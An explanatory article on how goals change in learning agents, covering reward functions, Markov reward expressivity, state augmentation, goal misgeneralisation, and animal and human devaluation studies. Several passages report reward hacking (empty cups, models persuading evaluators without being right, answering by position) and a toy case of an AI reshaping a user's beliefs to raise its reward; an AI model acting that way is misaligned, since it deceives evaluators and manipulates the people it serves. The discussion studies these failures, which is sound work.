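# Goal change and goal revision in learning agents

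## What a goal is in a learning agent, and the ways it can change

A learning agent is a system that acts, observes what follows, and uses its observations to act better later. The agent's goal is the standard for what counts as better. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies such agents most closely, this standard is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step. Designers write the rule before learning starts, and the agent's task is to maximize the total.

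People abandon goals, swap them, and sometimes discover that they wanted something else all along. Software that works for people has to keep up with these changes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that researchers typically take goals as fixed, though "fixed" covers several separate claims. Goal change is any change over time in what an agent pursues, whatever its cause. Goal revision is a change made in response to a reason or an instruction, while goal drift is a departure from an assigned goal that nobody instructed.

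### A robot that makes drinks

A household robot that makes drinks and has to recharge can serve as an example. The agent is the part of the robot that makes choices, and the environment is everything those choices affect, including the kitchen, the people and the robot's own battery. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the battery level as the whole state and assume that someone carries the robot to its dock when the battery runs out.

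| Battery | Action | Reward | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | serve a drink | +1 | low |
| low | serve a drink | +1 | flat |
| low | recharge | 0 | full |
| flat | wait for rescue | −10 | full |

This table is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that determines the next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. This MDP is deterministic, though most involve probabilities.

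A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state under a given policy.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot recharges whenever its battery is low. With a full battery, it earns 1 and its battery becomes low, so V(full) = 1 + 0.9 × V(low). With a low battery, it earns nothing and its battery becomes full again, so V(low) = 0.9 × V(full). Solving these equations gives V(full) ≈ 5.3 and V(low) ≈ 4.7. A robot that always serves earns 1, 1, −10 in a repeating cycle, and its value from a full battery is about −22.9.

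When the discount factor γ is 0, the robot counts only the next reward, so it chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 and ends up stranded in the hallway. In this table, recharging becomes the better choice once γ passes roughly 0.09. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that discounting keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite and favours finishing in fewer steps. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

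Values and policies both depend on the reward column. Suppose the household stops minding the rescues and somebody changes the reward for a rescue from −10 to −0.5. Always serving is now the better policy, at 5.5 against 5.3, but a robot that relies on its old stored values will keep recharging until it learns new ones.

Textbooks usually place the reward function outside the agent because it defines the task and the agent should not be able to change it. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* also describes an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Both arrangements can produce the same rewards, but when the goal is part of the agent, it is natural to ask what happens if it changes.

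### Goals as representations

According to Abel and Ho, goals steer behaviour rationally and combine with other goals and with knowledge about the world. A habit doesn't combine with knowledge in this way. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat with little training stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that the rat had a goal rather than a habit.

Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, one rat goes to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and another goes to the same big cheese by way of a small pink one. Averaging their routes could send a rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combines the two goals and then plans a route gets all three cheeses. So an agent's behaviour can change without its goal changing, and the two need separate descriptions.

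A reward function is one of many ways to represent a goal. A goal can also be a target state (such as a full cup on the desk), a weight vector that ranks several aims, a logical formula, a program that computes rewards, or the text of an instruction. Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages, which differ in what they can express and in how easily an algorithm can compute with them. Ordinary reward functions cannot express some goals.

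### Simple, fixed, time-invariant

The standard picture assumes that the scoring rule is simple, fixed and time-invariant. A rule is simple if it scores everything with one number, fixed if nothing the agent does or learns changes it, and time-invariant if it gives the same situation the same score whenever it occurs.

Whether a rule is fixed, time-invariant or simple are three independent questions. The score can be written as a function of the situation, the date, and the history of what the agent has done and learned. If the rule is fixed, the score does not depend on the history, and if it is time-invariant, the score does not depend on the date. Simplicity concerns only whether the function returns one number or several.

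Suppose the robot receives two separate scores at every step, one for drinks served and one for electricity used, and nobody combines them into a single number. Both scoring rules are permanent and neither depends on the date, so the goal fails only the simplicity condition. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) treats a single reward as the special case n = 1 of a list of n rewards. If the designer decides in advance how many drinks a unit of electricity is worth, the two scores can be combined into one and the goal is simple again.

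The robot could also have a single score that depends on the date. Coffee earns 1 until the end of May and 0 from the first of June, when the household gives up caffeine. The robot can't affect when this happens, so the rule is simple and fixed, but it is not time-invariant. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) uses the usual notation for such cases, a sequence of MDPs with a separate reward function Rₜ for each time step. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) explicitly distinguishes goals that change with time from goals that depend on the agent's history. It imagines an adversary that sets a new reward function for each episode. The goals are "oblivious" if the adversary chooses all of them before the first episode, and "adaptive" if it chooses them in response to what the agent has done. Oblivious goals can differ in every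 episode and still be fixed in the sense used here, because the agent's actions don't affect them.

Only fixedness fails when the robot itself changes the standard. Suppose it sweetens its owner's tea a little more each day, until plain tea, which used to earn 1 from the owner, earns 0. If it had left the sugar alone, plain tea would still earn 1 in ten years' time, so the change comes from the robot's actions and not from the passage of time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a class of models for this, called Dynamic Reward MDPs. In its toy example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores that action at −100, but the exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores it at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob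 gives at each step will always choose exposure.

Whether a goal counts as changing depends on what the state includes. If designers add the date or the owner's tastes to the state, they can write the changing goal as a fixed reward function. This is called state augmentation. Carroll and colleagues point out that state augmentation would not settle which of Bob's two rankings the system should serve.

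The same behaviour can also fit more than one description. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated agent explores a grid until it gets "thirsty", then its reward switches to reaching water as fast as possible. The paper models the switch as a function of the time step, but thirst could equally be part of the state, with the reward rule unchanged. Inferring a goal from behaviour alone is harder if the goal can change. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) explains, a fixed objective implies that some plain mapping from states to actions is optimal, whereas with changing intentions the observer has to distinguish a real change of intention from noise.

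### Four things that "the goal changed" can mean

In most everyday goal change, an agent replaces a subgoal, which it pursues because reaching it serves another goal, and keeps its final goal. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. Fixing the bicycle becomes the immediate goal, but the destination stays the same. Similarly, when the kettle is broken, the robot looks for a saucepan. The reward function doesn't have to change for this to happen. For example, the careful robot in the table alternates forever between serving and recharging under fixed rewards.

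Some planning systems manage goal changes explicitly. In the goal life cycle described in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), the system expands a goal into one or more plans and monitors them. When a plan fails, the system tries another, defers the goal until conditions improve, or in the worst case drops it and formulates new goals. The sequence of steps looks the same whether the dropped goal was a subgoal or the system's overall goal.

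A person can also give the same agent a new goal. If a robot learned in training to carry out both "tea to the kitchen" and "coffee to the study", it can switch from one order to the other without further learning. Such a robot is a goal-conditioned agent, whose policy takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. In the simplest version that Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward is 1 exactly when the state matches the goal.

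Agents can adapt to a new goal mid-episode even when training never included such a change. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents on a large range of simulated games, always with one goal per episode. The paper then tested them on 500 sampled tasks, with episodes 50% longer and a goal that changed a third of the way through. The agents scored almost the same as when their internal state was wiped at the moment of the change, as if a new episode had begun. The tasks were simple in that each goal had a single condition and the other players stood still.

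The new target may be a different set of weights on the agent's rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) considers users who change their minds about trade-offs, such as a household that starts to care more about saving electricity than about speed. An agent that has already learned policies for many trade-offs can switch to a policy that suits the new weights, without changing the underlying decision process or its list of rewards.

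Learning algorithms sometimes keep using values computed for old goals, though. UCBVI, a well-known exploration algorithm, caps its value estimates at those of the previous episode, which it computed under earlier goals. The performance bounds in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* therefore do not cover UCBVI when the goals depend on the agent's history.

An agent can also learn more about a goal that stays the same. For example, a robot may not know whether its owner prefers tea or coffee, even though the preference never changes. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* discusses problems of this type as contextual MDPs, in which rewards depend on a hidden, static parameter. The agent can hold a probability distribution over that parameter and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose a tea lover refuses an offered tea one time in ten, and a coffee lover seven times in ten. If the robot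 starts at even odds, a single refusal cuts the probability that its owner prefers tea from 50% to 12.5%, and the robot starts making coffee. Its goal is still to serve what its owner likes, though a visitor might think the goal had changed. If the preference really is static, a refusal from last year should count as much as one from yesterday, but if tastes can change, the robot should give older evidence less weight.

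The last kind of change replaces the final goal itself. For example, the owner sells the robot to a hotel, and a technician overwrites the reward function so that it rewards clean floors instead of drinks. Unlike the earlier changes, this one serves no goal the robot already had. Looking for a saucepan helps serve the drinks, and switching to coffee serves the owner's order or taste, but a robot that mops floors is worse by the standard of drinks served. Whether a change is of this kind depends on which goal one takes to be final. If the robot's final goal were "do what the current owner asks", clean floors would be a new target under the same final goal.

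### The reward in training and the goal the agent acquires

Overwriting a reward function is easy when behaviour is read directly from a table. It is harder in a neural network, because the reward function is normally outside the network. The training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network's parameters, and after training the network can run without rewards. It then acts on whatever goal training happened to produce.

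In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The usual example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells, is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A robot trained to bring its owner drinks could fail in the same way if the owner always sat in the study during training. Rewards for "drink reaches owner" and "drink reaches study" would have been identical, so the training data would not favour either goal.

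Misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was for the robot that keeps bringing tea to an empty study. In reward hacking, the reward itself is faulty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. For example, a robot that earns a point for each cup leaving the counter hacks its reward when it delivers empty cups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

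*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a precise definition, under which an agent misgeneralises its goal if it is capable in training, remains capable under new conditions, and pursues the wrong goal there. The paper proves that when the training situations don't distinguish the intended objective from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different one in other situations. It doesn't estimate how often this happens. It can also be difficult to decide whether an agent has misgeneralised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that one semi-formal definition from 2022 requires the agent to receive low reward but doesn't define "low".

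Language models show the same pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was correct for every question in the set, but the resulting policy learned to choose answers by their position.

Retraining on a new goal does not reliably remove the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on only one such goal. Another 96 trained on one goal and then a second, which in some cases shared a colour or shape with the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs,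 and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training determined these choices, but giving each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

Those scores depended on the whole training history. Agents tended to go for objects that shared features with their training goal, shape more than colour. The value they had learned for features of the first goal persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. For example, a robot that learned to fetch red cups and then black bowls might still head for a cup. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final values significantly. The last reward function therefore poorly predicted what an agent would pursue. These results come from toy mazes, chosen for experimental control, and do not show how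 large the effect is in bigger systems.

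## What a fixed reward function can and cannot express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if both men are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

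Suppose a household wants its robot to make tea this week and coffee next week. If one fixed reward function can express every goal, it can express this one, and nobody ever has to change the robot's rewards. Whether a fixed reward function can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal and what information the reward function is allowed to use.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

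In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. In the simplest version, the task is a list of acceptable policies. The reward function must be Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on that step's state and action, and perhaps on the next state. It expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some lists, no Markov reward function can express the task.

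For example, suppose the drinks robot serves one drink every morning and one every afternoon, and the household wants one tea and one coffee a day, in either order. The state is only the time of day, so the robot has four policies. The rewards are M₁ for morning tea, M₂ for morning coffee, A₁ for afternoon tea and A₂ for afternoon coffee.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| tea, then coffee | yes | M₁ + A₂ |
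| coffee, then tea | yes | M₂ + A₁ |
| tea both times | no | M₁ + A₁ |
| coffee both times | no | M₂ + A₂ |

The two acceptable rows add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies earn 10 a day, the other two earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, since it shrinks the afternoon rewards by the same factor in every row.

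This household always wants an afternoon drink that differs from the morning's, so its goal never changes. But someone who visited only in the afternoons would see it want coffee on some days and tea on others, depending on what the robot had served that morning. If the state also recorded the morning's drink, a reward of 1 for serving a different drink in the afternoon would express the goal. So the theorem shows what goes wrong when the state leaves out something the goal depends on, which can happen whether or not the goal changes.

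In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved only that there are tasks a Markov reward cannot express, and suggested that such tasks probably exist whenever a process has at least two states and two actions. Abel and Ho restate the theorem as holding for any finite process, which is too strong, because a Markov reward can express every possible list of acceptable policies when a process has one state and two actions. Experiments in the 2021 paper support the original suggestion. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting rewards could not express some of the lists. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

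Abel and colleagues also supply an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately while no single reward function expresses it in both, even when the environments share the same states and actions. A robot moved to a different house may therefore need a new reward function for the same task.

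Using several rewards at once can avoid this limit. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a list of rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases. For the household, one reward could count teas and another coffees, each with a minimum of one per day. Other goal languages also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with, among others, linear temporal logic, which states goals as formulas about the order of events. Each can rank policies in ways that the other cannot.

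### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking over histories and gambles between histories, rather than as a list of policies. A history is a complete sequence of observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward function can represent such a ranking exactly when the ranking meets five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new.

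This theorem concerns a single ranking of whole histories, which is not tied to any date. If a person ranks one history above another in May and reverses them in June, they have two rankings, and the theorem applies to each separately. The axioms therefore apply to changes that fit within a single ranking, such as wanting different things in different months.

Completeness means that, for any two histories, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This excludes a goal that is still partly unformed, such as that of someone who has yet to form an opinion on how much spilled tea they would accept for the sake of punctuality. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises the related worry that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all. An agent that is merely uncertain about what its owner likes can still satisfy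 completeness, because it can rank gambles over the possibilities.

Transitivity requires an agent that ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, to rank tea at least as high as water, so it forbids cycles. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee in May, coffee to water in June and water to tea in July. These preferences violate transitivity if we pool them into one undated ranking, but not if we count the same drink in different months as different outcomes.

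The household violates independence if it wants as many drinks as possible while keeping expected spills at or below 0.1 a day. Suppose careful service gives one drink and no spills, and fast service gives two drinks and 0.2 expected spills. The household prefers careful service, because fast service exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all that day. Fast service then gives one expected drink and 0.1 expected spills, which is within the limit, and careful service gives half an expected drink. The household now prefers fast service, even though the coin toss added the same chance of an idle day to both options.

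Once the coin has landed and the robot is to work, the same rule favours careful service again, so the plan has reversed although nobody's wishes have changed. Independence rules out such reversals. Bowling and colleagues show that it implies that the best way to continue from some point is still the best once that point is reached. Independence does allow plans that depend on new information, so a robot can intend to make coffee if a guest arrives and tea if nobody does.

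The continuity axiom requires that if tea is better than no drink, and no drink is better than a kitchen fire, some gamble between tea and a fire is exactly as good as no drink. This rules out absolute priorities, including a new goal that overrides the old one no matter how much of the old one is lost. The axiom allows a stop order to be worth a million drinks, but not to outrank every possible number of drinks.

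Temporal γ-indifference concerns two different futures that follow the same first step. Write u for the value of a history, t for the first step and h for what comes after it. The axiom holds when

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where the reward r(t) and the discount γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, depend only on that step. For two futures A and B, the reward r(t) cancels out, and the gap between their values becomes γ(t) times what it was. A first step can therefore preserve the gap, shrink it or wipe it out, but it can't reverse it.

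The one-of-each household breaks this axiom. After tea in the morning, it prefers coffee in the afternoon, and after coffee in the morning, it prefers tea. No ranking of the afternoon drinks on their own, even a tie, fits both preferences.

This axiom matters most for goal change because an instruction is also a step. If the instruction "coffee from now on" reverses the ranking of tea and coffee at every later step, a Markov reward can express this only if each later step also records which instruction is in force. The axiom does allow events that make everything afterwards count for less, or for nothing, such as the household selling the robot. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier derived a similar formula from the condition that preferences are memoryless. In their version, a step can also make what follows count for more, through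 a multiplier above 1, but it still cannot reverse a ranking.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward function still exists if it can depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is then the change in value, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial and note that the reward function may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent does not have.

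*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain natural tasks, including some that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk, and concludes that this refutes Sutton's reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues accept that such tasks exist and attribute them to preferences that violate an axiom. The two papers differ less over the mathematics than over whether such a preference still counts as a goal. This disagreement hardly matters to a designer whose users have such preferences, since the reward function can't represent them.

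### Preferences that reverse with time

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who rank options differently at different times. He imagined a man who makes the best possible plan for spending his money over the coming years but can reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the man will generally not follow his own plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

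The cause is how the man discounts future pleasures. He weights each one by how far away it is, so the weights shift as time passes. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. One discount rule that produces this behaviour divides each sum by one plus the number of days until payment. At the start, the $110 is worth 1.08 and the $100 0.99. On day 100, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55.

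A constant discount rate removes the reversal. At 5% a day, the $110 is worth $104.50 on day 100, compared with $100 for the immediate payment. Both values are smaller by the same factor when viewed from an earlier day, so their order stays the same. Strotz proved that when discounting depends only on distance from the present, only a constant rate never leads people to abandon their plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends his result to agents whose discount function changes with age. It also shows that an agent with a nearly consistent discount function will have little to regret in the changes of plan that it can foresee.

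Strotz distinguished between valuing something because its date is near and valuing it because of the date itself. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday. The weight he gives it because of his birthday stays the same as the day approaches. Similarly, the household that plans in May to give up caffeine in June has preferences that depend on the date, but in both months it agrees about what it should drink in each. Adding the date to the state fully handles the household's case, but not that of the man with the $100. His two options already have dates, and his ranking of them still reverses between day 0 and day 100.

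According to Strotz, people who know this about themselves have two strategies. They can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up. Strotz chose to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Or they can give up the ideal plan and pick the best one they will actually carry out. He thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and doubted that anyone could say which of them should decide. Writing one reward function for such a person means choosing the preferences of one of these individuals, or some compromise among them.

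### Putting the change into the state

Defenders of fixed rewards have a general reply called state augmentation, which is to add whatever the goal depends on to the state. Suppose a robot makes one purchase that must last two days, and its user wants tea on day 1 and coffee on day 2. A tea pack scores 5 on a tea day and 0 on a coffee day, and a mixed pack scores 3 on either.

| Pack | Total if the reward treats both days as tea days | Total if the state includes the date |
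|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| mixed | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A robot with a fixed reward for tea buys the tea pack. If the state includes the date, the reward function can stay fixed and still score the same pack differently on different days. The robot then buys the mixed pack, which leaves the user one point better off.

A robot whose owner replaces the tea reward with a coffee reward on the morning of day 2 also buys the tea pack. Its reward on day 1 gives no value to coffee, and the new reward arrives too late to undo the purchase. Augmentation does better only because the robot has information on day 1 about what its owner will want on day 2.

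The reply applies to many cases. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a process stationary if the probabilities of the next state and reward stay the same over time. Adding the date to the state makes any process stationary in this sense, because whatever varied with time now varies with the state. We can add needs such as hunger to the state in the same way. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies agents that choose their own goals and notes that we can rewrite even these as ordinary decision processes with a larger state.

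### What the reply costs

Someone has to know the later goal, or at least its probability. Let p be the chance that the user wants coffee on day 2. The expected score of the tea pack is 10 − 5p, so the mixed pack is better only if p is above 0.8. A robot that estimates p at 0.7 buys the tea pack, and if the user then asks for coffee, the choice was sensible but turned out badly. If the user asks for hot chocolate, which nobody thought of, neither the state nor the reward function has an entry for it.

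Some researchers therefore leave the change outside the state. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the reward stays constant for a while and then shifts for reasons outside the agent's control, such as demand moving from one location to another. This approach doesn't require a list of future goals, but an agent that plans only with its current reward would buy the tea pack.

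The state space also grows. The robot that serves and recharges has three battery levels. Adding the day of the year gives 1,095 states, and adding which of five drinks the household currently wants gives 5,475. If the goal depends on every drink served in the past month, with one serving a day and three drinks to choose from, there are about 200 trillion possible records. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A full date, such as 3 July 2027, also occurs only once, so the robot can't learn what it leads to through repeated experience, as it can with a low battery.

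Gershman points out that an agent that keeps its goal separate can, once it has settled on a goal, look for the best policy in a much smaller state space. However, it may persist with a goal it should have dropped, whereas an agent that plans over the full augmented state considers every goal switch as part of the same planning problem.

An agent normally does not need rewards after training, but some kinds of state augmentation require them. In some agents that balance several objectives, for example, the state includes a running total of past rewards, which the agent has to keep updating after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses one solution, in which the agent learns a model of the rewards during training and keeps using it afterwards.

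A less visible drawback of augmentation is that it turns a change of goal into a change of circumstances. For the robot with the date in its state, a coffee day is a circumstance like rain, and the robot can score higher in some circumstances than in others. The tea pack would score 10 if the user wanted tea on both days, but the robot can score at most 6 when the user switches to coffee. If the state contains the user's current wish instead of the date, and the robot can talk the user out of coffee, its reward function favours doing so. The system that turned Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories had the same kind of incentive.

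Once the state is augmented with the agent's history, a fixed reward function can fit any agent whose actions are determined by that history. The function gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent would have taken anyway and 0 for any other. The agent maximises this function however often it changes what it pursues, so the existence of such a function can't settle whether the agent's goal has changed.

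### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho make that question more precise by borrowing the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, they propose, the reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is the ranking of policies that it produces. If a designer multiplies every number in the robot's reward table by ten, the robot still ranks its policies the same way, so the goal has a new form but the same meaning.

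Other changes of form are riskier. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If there is no penalty for slower days, her best strategy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up, collecting the reward each time she speeds up. To leave the original goal intact, she must also penalise herself for getting slower. A classic result from 1999 shows that, in general, the extra reward for a step has to be the difference between a score for the new situation and a score for the old one.

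Two ways of stating a goal can recommend much the same behaviour but differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because a planner can start by choosing a dish. Markov rewards owe much of their popularity to a similar advantage, since they fit dynamic programming, a family of methods that builds up long-term values one step at a time. Being convenient for computation does not mean that they can express more goals.

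Abel and Ho do not apply the distinction to goals that change over time, but it helps explain the purchase. The robot whose reward someone replaces on day 2 ranks the tea pack first when it shops, and the robot with the date in its state ranks the mixed pack first. By Abel and Ho's test, the robots' goals on day 1 differ in meaning. Augmentation has therefore replaced an agent whose goal changes with one that had a longer-sighted goal from the start, rather than just rewriting the change of goal in other symbols. The two robots would behave alike if each day had its own purchase, because nothing the robot did on day 1 would then affect how well it could serve coffee on day 2.

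## How goals change in animals and people

A fixed reward function can describe a changing goal if the state includes whatever the goal depends on. How well this describes animals and people depends on how their goals change. A thirsty animal loses interest in water after a few minutes of drinking, while a person may take years to acquire a new value. A model of goal change has to predict how quickly behaviour follows the change, whether the animal needs new experience first, and how it acquires new goals.

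### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists test whether an animal is pursuing a goal by making the goal worthless and watching whether the animal stops, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a sip of a nutrition drink, chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. In the final stage of training, a press produced a sip only after an unpredictable interval that averaged 30 seconds. One group spent two days on this stage and the other seven.

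Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes. On one test day it got the flavour it had been working for, and on another day it got the other flavour, to control for general fullness. It then had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing earned nothing. If pressing had earned rewards, the mice could have pressed out of habit, tasted a drink they were tired of and learned to press less. Without rewards, they could rely only on their memory of which flavour the lever gave and how much of it they had just drunk.

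The mice trained for two days pressed significantly less after filling up on their own flavour, while those trained for seven days pressed about equally on both test days. The seven-day group also kept pressing when drinks came automatically every 20 seconds and each press restarted the wait, so that pressing reduced the number of rewards they got.

All the mice had drunk their fill, but only the briefly trained ones changed their behaviour. The mice trained for longer resemble a robot that relies on old stored values after someone has changed its rewards. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with seven days of training became sensitive to devaluation again, so long training had not erased what they knew about the lever.

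The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues found that people trained for three days kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to replicate this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports that extensive training on a response that avoided shocks did not produce habits either. Some researchers who attempted replications concluded that the food task creates habits within a single day.

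Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money, and devalued one of the two outcomes by making it cost participants money. Among 107 participants, the amount of training made no difference, and most adjusted their responses to the new value. Habit-like behaviour was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, including people who had misunderstood the instructions. So when someone persists, either they are acting out of habit after their goal has changed or their goal never changed, and researchers need separate evidence of what the person wants to tell which.

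### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

Devaluation takes value away from a familiar reward. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead gave value to something rats had only ever found disgusting. They squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater through a tube into the mouths of 12 rats. Before each squirt, a particular metal lever appeared and a sound played. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats reliably turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

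One night, the rats received injections that mimic a severe sodium shortage, a state they had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so general excitement doesn't explain the change. After their sodium levels recovered, the attraction partly reversed.

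Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's value at each encounter, using the body's current state and a memory of the taste that followed the cue. If the value were a running average of past outcomes, the salt lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt in their new state.

In some earlier experiments, though, sodium-depleted rats did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue explains the different results. The same change in the body can therefore make a cue attractive immediately without changing a learned action. This is a problem for any model in which a single stored goal drives all behaviour.

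They explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds log κ to the value the animal has learned, where κ reflects the current state of the brain. If the learned value is −3, the cue's value stays at −3 when κ is 1 and rises to about +2 when κ is 150. Since the rats' interest in the sugar lever did not rise, κ cannot boost every cue equally.

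### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward itself from the needs of the body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or water, has an ideal level called the set point. The animal's drive is its distance from the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

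reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose the set point for water is 100, and a drink raises the level by 20.

| Water level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The animal should seek the drink when the water level is below 90 and avoid it when the level is above 90. Its effective goal reverses while the formula stays the same. This is a form of state augmentation, in which the water level is added to the state.

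In this simple version, a drink is worth as much at level 80 as at level 50, although thirstier animals work harder for water. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each gap to a power n, adds up the gaps for all needs, and takes the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward for the drink is 1,600 at level 50 and 400 at level 80. A large need also reduces the reward for meeting a smaller one. If the animal at level 80 is also 50 units short of food, the reward for the same drink falls to about 32, because hunger now dominates the total. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this effect with the example that people do not play chess on an empty stomach.

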